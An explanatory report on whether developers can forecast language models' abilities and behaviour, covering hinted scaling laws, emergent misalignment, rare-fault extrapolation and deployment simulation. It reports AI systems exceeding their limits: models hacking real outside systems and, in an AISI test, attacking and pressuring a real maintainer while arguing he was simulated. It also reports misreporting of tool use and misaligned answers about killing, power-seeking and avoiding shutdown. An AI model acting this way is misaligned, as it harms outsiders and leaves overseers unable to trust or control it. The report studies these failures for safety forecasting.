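Several later results suggest that, if the training data stay the same, developers can learn most of what they need to know about a model's abilities from its loss. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models at different stages of training. Some were transformers, the usual design for language models, and others used a very different design called Mamba. Models that had learned from the same data and had the same loss on general text also had nearly the same loss on test questions, whatever their size or design. Changing the data altered this relationship a good deal, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly.

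The researchers measured the loss on the correct answers rather than how many questions the models got right. On one set of hard science questions, the Mamba models never did better than guessing, yet their loss followed the curve just as well as on other tests. A developer could have predicted that loss accurately without learning when the model would start to get questions right.

In their 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues found a similar correspondence for accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Models with 4 to 268 million parameters and equal loss tended to have similar scores, as long as they were trained on the same mixture of data. But the curve connecting loss and score could be irregular.

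So a developer who has tested one model with a loss of 2.0 has a good idea of how another design with the same data and the same loss would perform. This helps her choose the cheaper design. But if no model trained on that data has yet reached a loss of 1.8, she cannot predict from loss alone what such a model will be able to do. If she improves the data for her next model, she also can't assume that it will perform like an earlier model with the same loss.

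Loss is a much poorer guide when the models come from different companies. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The models differed in their data and later training, and their loss on web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their scores.

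Patel and colleagues got better results by giving each model an expert's solution and measuring how well it predicted each next token. The experts were three other language models, whose solutions were sometimes wrong. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still be able to predict the rest of a good step from its beginning. They computed 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's token was the model's most likely prediction, and trained a simple program to combine them. The correlation rose to 0.81 on tests that weren't used to train the program. In another experiment, they used statistics from early in training to predict test scores after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

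### Hinted scaling laws

If all the small models score close to zero on a test, there is no trend to extrapolate. The most direct attempt to solve this problem was *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026). They made the test easier by giving the models part of the solution, and then worked out how the models would score without this help.

The researchers gave hints in three ways, each with an adjustable level H. In the first, they showed the model the beginning of a worked solution, so H = 0.3 meant the first 30 percent. In the second, called masking, they showed it the whole solution with some of the words blanked out at random. They removed the final answer in both cases. In the third, they multiplied a stronger model's raw score for each possible token by H and added the result to the weaker model's score before drawing the next token. At H = 0, every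 method is the same as the original test.

Models' scores rose smoothly as they were shown more of each solution, even if they scored almost nothing without that help. The clearest results come from Delphi, an openly available series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations scored almost nothing without help. When shown half the words of each solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 percent.

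Van Adrichem and colleagues described the effects of hints and size with a single formula:

accuracy = max[ F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃) ], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, or of the number of parameters. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is the minimum score, A is the highest score the curve can reach, and L is the curve's lower end. The researchers fitted these three constants and the three βs to the small models' scores at every hint level. To forecast a larger model's score, they put in its C and set H to zero.

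The forecast works because hints can substitute for compute in the bracketed sum. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, raising H from 0 to 0.5 adds 4 to the sum, the same as raising C by 2, which means using a hundred times as much compute. According to the formula, a model trained with 10²¹ operations and given hints at level 0.5 would score the same as an unaided model trained with 10²³. A developer could therefore learn something about the larger model before training it.

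The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ operations, got 25.9 percent of the GSM8K problems right. The formula predicted this score to within 3 percentage points from the scores of models that were trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and given hints from a stronger model. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models trained with up to 10²² operations. When fitted to only the three smallest models, it was too high. When all the scores are close to zero, tiny differences between them can drastically change the curve's prediction.

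They also tested four families of finished models on AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, and on some questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The ordinary curve, fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the largest would score nearly 100 percent on AIME, but that model scored 12 percent. The average of the forecasts from the first two kinds of hint was off by 3 points. Across all four families, the median error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

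A useful hint leaves the model part of the problem to solve, so that a better model can do more with it. If the researchers had simply told the models the right answer on a random fraction H of the questions, every model that could not solve any of the problems unaided would have scored exactly H, whether it was close to solving them or nowhere near.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a two-step method on Delphi, first predicting a model's loss on the worked solutions and then converting that loss into a score. When fitted only to the small models, the method predicted scores of almost zero, because those models' results didn't show how to convert a lower loss into right answers. Adding stronger models from elsewhere solved that problem, but small errors in the predicted loss then caused large errors in the score. A company training the strongest model in the world couldn't use this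 fix, because it would have no stronger models to add.

The method has several limits:

- Delphi was the only series that its developers had trained specifically to study the effects of size. The models in the other families may differ in other ways as well, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining error is the formula's fault.
- A weak model may be unable to use a hint. Delphi models below 10²² operations got at most 12 percent right even after reading an entire solution without its final answer. Hints from a stronger model worked better, but that model had to divide text into the same tokens.
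- Random differences between training runs still matter. With three runs at most sizes, the forecasts for Delphi using a stronger model were off by 3.3 points on average. With one run at each size, the average error was 10.2 points.
- The main comparisons left out cases in which every model scored zero, since there was nothing interesting to forecast. A developer can't leave these cases out, because she doesn't know beforehand whether an ability will appear, and a method that predicts too many abilities could give her false alarms.

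All the large models already existed when the researchers made these forecasts. A stricter test would be to publish a forecast before training a model and score it afterward. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope safety teams will be able to use the method to estimate the size at which models acquire dangerous abilities, but they did not try it on safety tests. For an AI agent that carries out a long task, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the agent finish the task. This could be useful for tests of hacking ability, in which a single attempt by a leading model can cost $3,000 to $5,000.

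### Abilities that nobody thought to test

All these methods forecast scores on tests that someone has already written. Hinting also requires someone to solve the problems and write out the reasoning. A developer who worries about a particular ability, such as breaking into computers, can write a test for it and forecast when models will pass, but she can't use these methods to discover abilities she hasn't thought to test for.

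Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a language model accepts any text, so some of its abilities may remain unknown until someone happens to enter the right prompt. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues also asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would commit another crime. The researchers thought nobody should use a model for this, and chose the task to show how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed as models get larger. Developers of a general-purpose model would have had little reason to test for it.

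A forecast for a known test can also miss what people will later get a model to do. Wei and colleagues report that large models solve more math word problems if they write out the steps before answering. This worked only for models with around 100 billion parameters, so tests on small models didn't show that it would help larger ones. Someone who had correctly forecast a large model's score without this technique would have underestimated what the same model could do with it.

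Developers can narrow the gap by writing more tests and asking outsiders to suggest some. Zhou and colleagues' ratings of what a question demands may also help, because they let a predictor estimate a model's success on kinds of question it has not seen. But someone still has to supply the question, and the predictor needs a record of the model's earlier answers, so it cannot be used before the model is built.

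The online shop's developer could forecast how well a larger model will answer questions about refunds, since she has thousands of old messages and good replies to them. The same model might also be able to tell from a customer's orders that he is seriously ill, though whether it would mention this to him is a question about its conduct. The developer is unlikely to have a test for this ability, and she may not think of writing one until a customer complains.

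## Whether developers can foresee how a trained model will behave

A language model that can tell from a customer's orders that he is seriously ill might mention it to him, alert the shop's staff or say nothing. The developer can't predict which from a forecast of the model's abilities, because it is able to do all three. Its training examples can also be a misleading guide to how it will behave, as an experiment in early 2025 showed.

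### Training on insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, started with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives an example. The user wants a script that fetches alerts from the web, and the assistant writes a filter that should accept only addresses belonging to the user's company. A dot in the filter's notation stands for any character, so the filter also accepts some lookalike addresses that an outsider could register.

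The researchers then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Many of its answers were normal, but others expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. About 20 percent of its answers to eight questions were misaligned. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen beforehand, the rate was 6 percent, which is a better estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

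Versions of GPT-4o that learned from secure code did not answer this way, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Another control model learned from examples in which the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. That model hardly ever gave misaligned answers either. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

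Specialists did not expect this. Before releasing the results, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Owain Evans, a member of the team, the researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are weaker evidence than scored forecasts, because nobody had to state a probability. Still, these researchers probably would not have warned a developer who asked them for advice.

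Later work showed that the effect is also uneven. Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They compared a version of each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version wrote about hunting the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again became more misaligned after training on insecure code, but only two of twelve openly available models did so in both of two runs with different random seeds. Three others did so in only one run, so a developer who had tried one of those models once could have reached either conclusion.

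### Causes and early warnings

The most popular explanation is that training on insecure code changes which character the model plays. A model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of people. Someone who secretly hands over unsafe code is probably malicious, so the easiest way for training to make such replies more likely may be to make the model act like a malicious person in general. In 2025 a team at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to such characters. Adjusting these patterns strengthened or weakened the misalignment. The explanation also fits the computer security class case, because someone who supplies flawed code for a class when asked is not malicious.

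Research doesn't yet let developers predict how much damage a given dataset will do. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that training on bad medical, sports or financial advice has similar effects, but that training on insecure code has different ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with the same rate of misaligned answers on the original eight questions can be misaligned in different ways, so that rate alone gives a developer little idea of what to expect. Starting with a better-behaved model doesn't seem to help much either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what four models read about AI during pretraining. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

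Schreiber and Goldstein consider the problem avoidable. In their runs, models had on average learned 93 percent of the insecure coding task before any misalignment was detectable, so training could be stopped early. But developers have to know what to test for at each stage, which nobody did before 2025. Fixes can also make the misalignment harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies, such as mixing the insecure code with harmless conversations, can leave a model that behaves well on ordinary questions but not on questions that resemble its coding examples.

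A warning would be more useful before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activity inside a model as it read a test question could help predict how misaligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict misalignment mainly from the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of misconduct, such as flattery and deception. Each test had 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. For each combination of model, dataset and misconduct, a forecaster had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning would make the misconduct clearly more common.

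Leading language models were poor at this when the researchers simply asked them. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, and models that forecast the effect on themselves scored 0.45. A purpose-built forecaster did better, with 0.80. It combined four numbers:

- how often that kind of misconduct had appeared after earlier fine-tuning
- how consistently the new data pushed a model toward it, in the judgment of an AI that read a sample
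- how strongly the data pushed toward any of the 16 kinds
- how often the model already chose the misaligned option

The forecaster relied almost entirely on the third number, which fits the idea that training changes a whole character and not just one habit.

Its forecasts were only moderately informative. Misconduct became more common in about 22 percent of the test cases, so always predicting 22 percent would give a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172. The forecaster scored 0.134, a skill score of about 0.22, where 1 is perfect. The test was demanding, though, because the models and datasets were new to the forecaster and the models were stronger than those it had learned from. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranked the cases almost as well when given the same four numbers, but its probabilities were so far off that it scored 0.206, worse than always predicting 22 percent.

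Choosing an option on a test is also different from misbehaving in a conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecaster to find and remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, models trained on the rest did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer simulated conversations was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster had also learned from a large record of models that had already gone wrong in the 16 ways it was used to predict, and nobody had such a record when Betley and colleagues ran their experiment.

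### Faults that occur once in a million uses

A developer who can't predict conduct from the data can still test the finished model. Betley and colleagues' model misbehaved often enough for a few dozen questions to expose it, but many faults are much rarer. Suppose the shop's model has a one-in-a-million chance, each time anyone uses it, of telling a customer to take a dangerous dose of medicine. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 tests is

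1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent. In 100 million uses, the developer should expect it 100 times. If all 10,000 tests go well, she can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow some 30,000 dangerous replies.

The rate of a behavior also depends on which situations are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. But three of the four cases came from about 141,000 security tests in which Anthropic thought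 a model might have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. The second rate is more relevant to a company planning to let a model hack into test systems on the open internet.

Anthropic had described milder forms of this conduct in earlier reports on its models, but considered the new cases more serious. Its developers had seen the tendency but had not foreseen how far it would go.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

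A fault that occurs on average once in a million messages could have the same tiny chance of occurring with every message, or it could occur every time with one message in a million. Usually the pattern is somewhere between these extremes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this variation to estimate risks that had not appeared in testing. It measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behavior. A thousand test queries may all produce acceptable replies, but some will have had a higher elicitation probability than others.

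The method works as follows.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by generating many replies to it or by calculating the probability the model gives to a particular harmful reply.
2. Keep the ten highest and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p does.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, such as one query in 100 or one in 1,000, and fit a straight line.
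4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It allows three shapes for the far end of a distribution, and Jones and colleagues assumed the one that produces a line, known as the Gumbel. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, the line means that

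−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ,

where C and k are constants that come from the fit.

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 tests and gets the first two rows of this table. (The real method fits ten points.) Written as powers of ten, the probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase.

| Queries this risky or worse | Elicitation probability | Source |
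|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tests |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Tests |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

None of the replies in her tests was harmful, but among 100,000 customers she should expect one to write a message that triggers the fault about once in every 60 times it is sent.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on large sets of queries they generated, which asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small set to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a larger set would be. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all the set sizes they tried. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more.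 Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The researchers also tested the method on behavior that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then offered it choices between an acceptable action and a bad one, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when none of the instructions in the small set made the bad choice more likely than the acceptable one, and in those cases the average error was 14 points.

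The method assumes that people will keep asking the same kinds of question, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, while going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses would mean extrapolating to 10,000 times as many. And the ten riskiest test queries can't reveal a fault that needs an unusual trigger if none of them contains it, as in *Conditional misalignment*.

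### Forecasts that OpenAI checked against real use

The best way to test whether developers can foresee a model's behavior is to have them write down a forecast before release and then compare it with what the model does. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a test. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded forecasts of how often the model would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about its use of tools or producing forbidden sexual content. It also worked out what the same method would have predicted for earlier GPT-5 models. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

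To forecast how often a new model will misbehave, OpenAI takes recent conversations with the current model, deletes the model's last reply, has the new model write another, and counts the bad replies. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about 10. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, in 92 percent of cases the method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common.

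OpenAI compared this with assuming that each rate would stay the same. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, reports that the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases in which the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5. These cases favored the simulation, because assuming no change was bound to be wrong by more than that factor in all 11. The simulation also did better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult test questions in all four cases where the company could compare them. This is a fairer comparison, although four cases are very few.

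The simulation also revealed a behavior that nobody had put on the list. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI found that an automated review of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. The company identified no other new kind of misalignment in the real conversations it studied, so it could test the review's ability to catch new kinds on only this one case.

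Most of the error, especially in the worst forecasts, came from imperfect imitation of the real service. For instance, search results and the files a model can open change. OpenAI expects to reduce this error with better engineering. Changes in what users ask caused less of the error, but the models in the study were closely related, and people might use a very different model differently.

Imitating the service is harder for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original files and a record of past responses, a program did no better than chance at telling simulated tasks from real ones.

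The method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it would miss the shop's one-in-a-million fault. It also relies on private conversations. When OpenAI instead tried it on WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside auditor could therefore make useful but less accurate forecasts.

These forecasts are much better than the surprise at emergent misalignment would suggest, but OpenAI had more information to work from. It had the finished model and a huge sample of the situations in which the model would be used, whereas colleagues of Betley's team had only a description of the training.

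### What a model says about an attack and what it does

Asking a model what it thinks of an action would be an easier way to predict its behavior. People who say something is wrong usually do it less often. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave researchers a chance to check whether the same is true of language models.

In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model was left connected to the internet, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt did no real-world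 harm.

Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the models acted "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". A configuration error left the tasks without an apparent solution, which may have pushed the models toward desperate ones. AISI also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

The behavior was not rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. At that rate, ten trial runs would have had about a 90 percent chance of revealing it. But someone would have had to think of testing the model on an unsolvable task with a live internet connection, preferably in a setup where it could not affect outsiders.

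*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined what the model believed about the maintainer it targeted. During the incident, the model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, better information should have stopped it. During long tasks, a model periodically writes itself a summary of what it has done. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue the task from each edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately used each summary to ask it about the maintainer and the rules.

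With about four additions of evidence about the victim, the model leaned toward answering that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. It gave this answer more often as more evidence was added. But no amount of evidence stopped the attack, and with all 16 additions the model continued it in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs.

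Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. The size of the gap between the models' words and actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

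Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer. All of them supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

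Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about harm to real people. In the other runs, the model did not visibly act against its own judgment, because it had not made one until someone asked. A shop assistant rushing to finish an order may likewise do something he would call careless if a colleague asked him about it.

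A model's behavior in one situation also did not reliably predict its behavior in another. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, though it had often continued the attack in the replays of the original incident. Those replays began with an attack already under way, which may have made it easier to continue. GPT-5.5's reasoning for holding back in the new exercises was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm or the rules, so its rate might rise above zero if those obstacles were removed.

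A model's stated judgment could still be a useful check, even if it poorly predicts what the model will do. Ordinary software could pause an agent before any action that affects outsiders, ask a separate copy of the model whether the action is harmful, and block it if the answer is yes. With the fuller summaries, this check would have stopped many of the attacks that Mythos 5 carried out. With the original summary, it would often have failed because the copy would have produced the same bad arguments that the maintainer was not real.

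## Whether more capable models are more or less predictable

Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models of its time, and it surprised the people testing it. One incident can't show that models become harder to predict as they improve, though, and "predictable" can mean several things. Suppose the online shop replaces its language model with a more capable one. The developer might want to know:

- how often the new model will fail
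- whether she can tell beforehand which messages it will get wrong
- whether it will make the same mistake every time it receives the same message
- whether it will treat customers the way it treated her test messages

The new model could be better than the old one in some of these ways and worse in others.

### How often models fail

More capable models fail less often on the same tasks, which is roughly what "more capable" means. Models are still improving. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading models, judged Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than the company's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

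More capable models make fewer mistakes per step, but people give them longer tasks, which can cancel the gain. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. It will complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A better agent that gets 99.9 percent of steps right will complete about 90 percent of these tasks. If its users then give it 1,000-step tasks, its success rate falls to about 37 percent. They get much more work out of it, but it fails about as often per task as the old one did.

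An agent can also become more capable without becoming much more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether agents get the same result each time, cope with small changes to a task, are less confident when they are likely to be wrong, and avoid harm. On these measures combined, agents improved only slightly over 24 months of model development.

A lower failure rate also improves a forecaster's average Brier score, even if she can't tell which tasks the model will fail. She may miss a larger share of the failures than before, since few people carefully check a model that is nearly always right.

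### Which questions they get wrong

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues, some of whom later built the predictors that use 19 numbers, published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. ("Instructable" models have had extra training to follow instructions.) The paper compared models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the largest models got some of them wrong, so users had to check answers at every level of difficulty.

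Earlier models often avoided questions they could not answer. The larger, more instructable ones were much more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers often missed the mistakes. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 30 can be more useful than one that gets 80 right and 20 wrong, if the user can't tell which 20 are wrong. Rewording a question changed the larger models' answers less often, which made them more predictable in that respect, although some questions remained sensitive to wording.

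Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and not all newer models have continued the trend toward declining fewer questions. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.1 says the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. But Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 made things up much less often than Sonnet 4.6. How readily a model says it doesn't know seems to depend more on its training than on its size.

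A well-calibrated model's confidence estimates can help users find its mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that calibration, safety and the ability to cope with small changes generally improve with model size.

Larger models are also less sensitive to rewording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. The larger ones were more accurate, and their answers were more consistent when the researchers paraphrased a question. Letting the models reason before answering also helped, but paraphrasing still changed many of their answers.

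*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gives a model credit for an instruction only if the model follows all ten slightly different versions of it. GPT-5 scored 18.3 percent lower by this standard than on the original instructions, and the smallest Qwen3 model scored 61.8 percent lower. Even a low failure rate on each version can produce a large drop, since a model that followed each version 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all ten only about 82 percent of the time. Newer and larger models generally did better, but the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters was more reliable than the one with 32 billion, although it was less accurate on the original instructions.

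These results show that newer models make fewer mistakes and that users have somewhat better clues to where those mistakes are, but they do not establish any class of easy questions on which users can stop checking.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model may give the same wrong answer to a question every time, or a wrong answer only on some attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each kind of failure contributes to models' errors, to test a theory that more intelligent beings and organizations pursue goals less single-mindedly and act more like a "hot mess".

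Whether an AI fails consistently or inconsistently matters for safety. An AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal could cause the kind of catastrophe that alignment researchers have long warned about. Inconsistent failures would look more like industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

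To separate the two, they asked each model the same question many times. The bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Then

error = bias² + variance,

and the error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

For a set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A result of 0 means the model's mistakes are completely consistent, and a result near 1 means they come almost entirely from variation between attempts.

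Suppose a model passes a single question with probability p, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. A perfect model would always score 1, so the average squared error is 1 − p. The bias is also 1 − p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p), which is a fraction p of the error.

| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
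| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

On a single pass/fail question, error-incoherence therefore equals the success rate. By this measure, a model that passes nine times out of ten is much less coherent than one that always fails, which counts as perfectly coherent.

Error-incoherence also differs from the unpredictability score. A forecaster who knows a model's success rate but not its random seed can reach an average Brier score equal to the variance. As the success rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, that score improves from 0.25 to 0.09, so the result becomes easier to predict even though error-incoherence increases.

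The measure is more informative for a set of questions. A steady model and an erratic model could both average 90 percent correct on ten yes/no questions. The steady model always gets the same question wrong, so its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic model has a 10 percent chance of getting each question wrong, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. A user can learn which question not to ask the steady model. With the erratic model, she can ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 99 percent of the time.

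### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. In SWE-bench, they were asked to fix reported problems in real software. They also answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

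They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, with a new random seed each time. On MMLU and GPQA, they also varied the worked examples that came before the question. For SWE-bench, they applied the pass/fail calculation to each of the small tests that check whether the software works. For the multiple-choice questions, their main measure compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, and the squared-error version led to similar conclusions.

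The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. It was also higher for longer series of actions on SWE-bench. The open-ended safety questions had no right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers converted the answers into numerical codes and measured how much the codes varied. This variation also increased with the length of the reasoning. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

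Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance rather than bias, was lower on easy questions but higher on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate at every difficulty level, while variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones.

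A larger model can be better whether its error-incoherence falls or rises. Suppose a small model gets each of ten easy questions right 80 percent of the time, and a large one always gets the same nine right and the tenth wrong. Error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0, and accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent. Now suppose the small model always gets ten hard questions wrong, and the large one gets each right half the time. Error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5, but the user is much better off because accuracy rises from 0 to 50 percent.

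Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers of several sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest value of a formula. They then let each model work from its own previous steps. Larger models came closer to the lowest value, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably. This artificial task is a controlled test of their question, but it is very different from a model that might have learned the wrong aim from people's ratings.

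Their evidence from human judgments is weaker. In an earlier survey, one group ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This result may reflect what people associate with the two words more than how predictable the ranked subjects are.

Averaging several answers made the errors more consistent, as theory predicts. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. An agent can't average away an email it has already sent, so this remedy works best for questions and reversible actions.

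### Objections to "incoherence"

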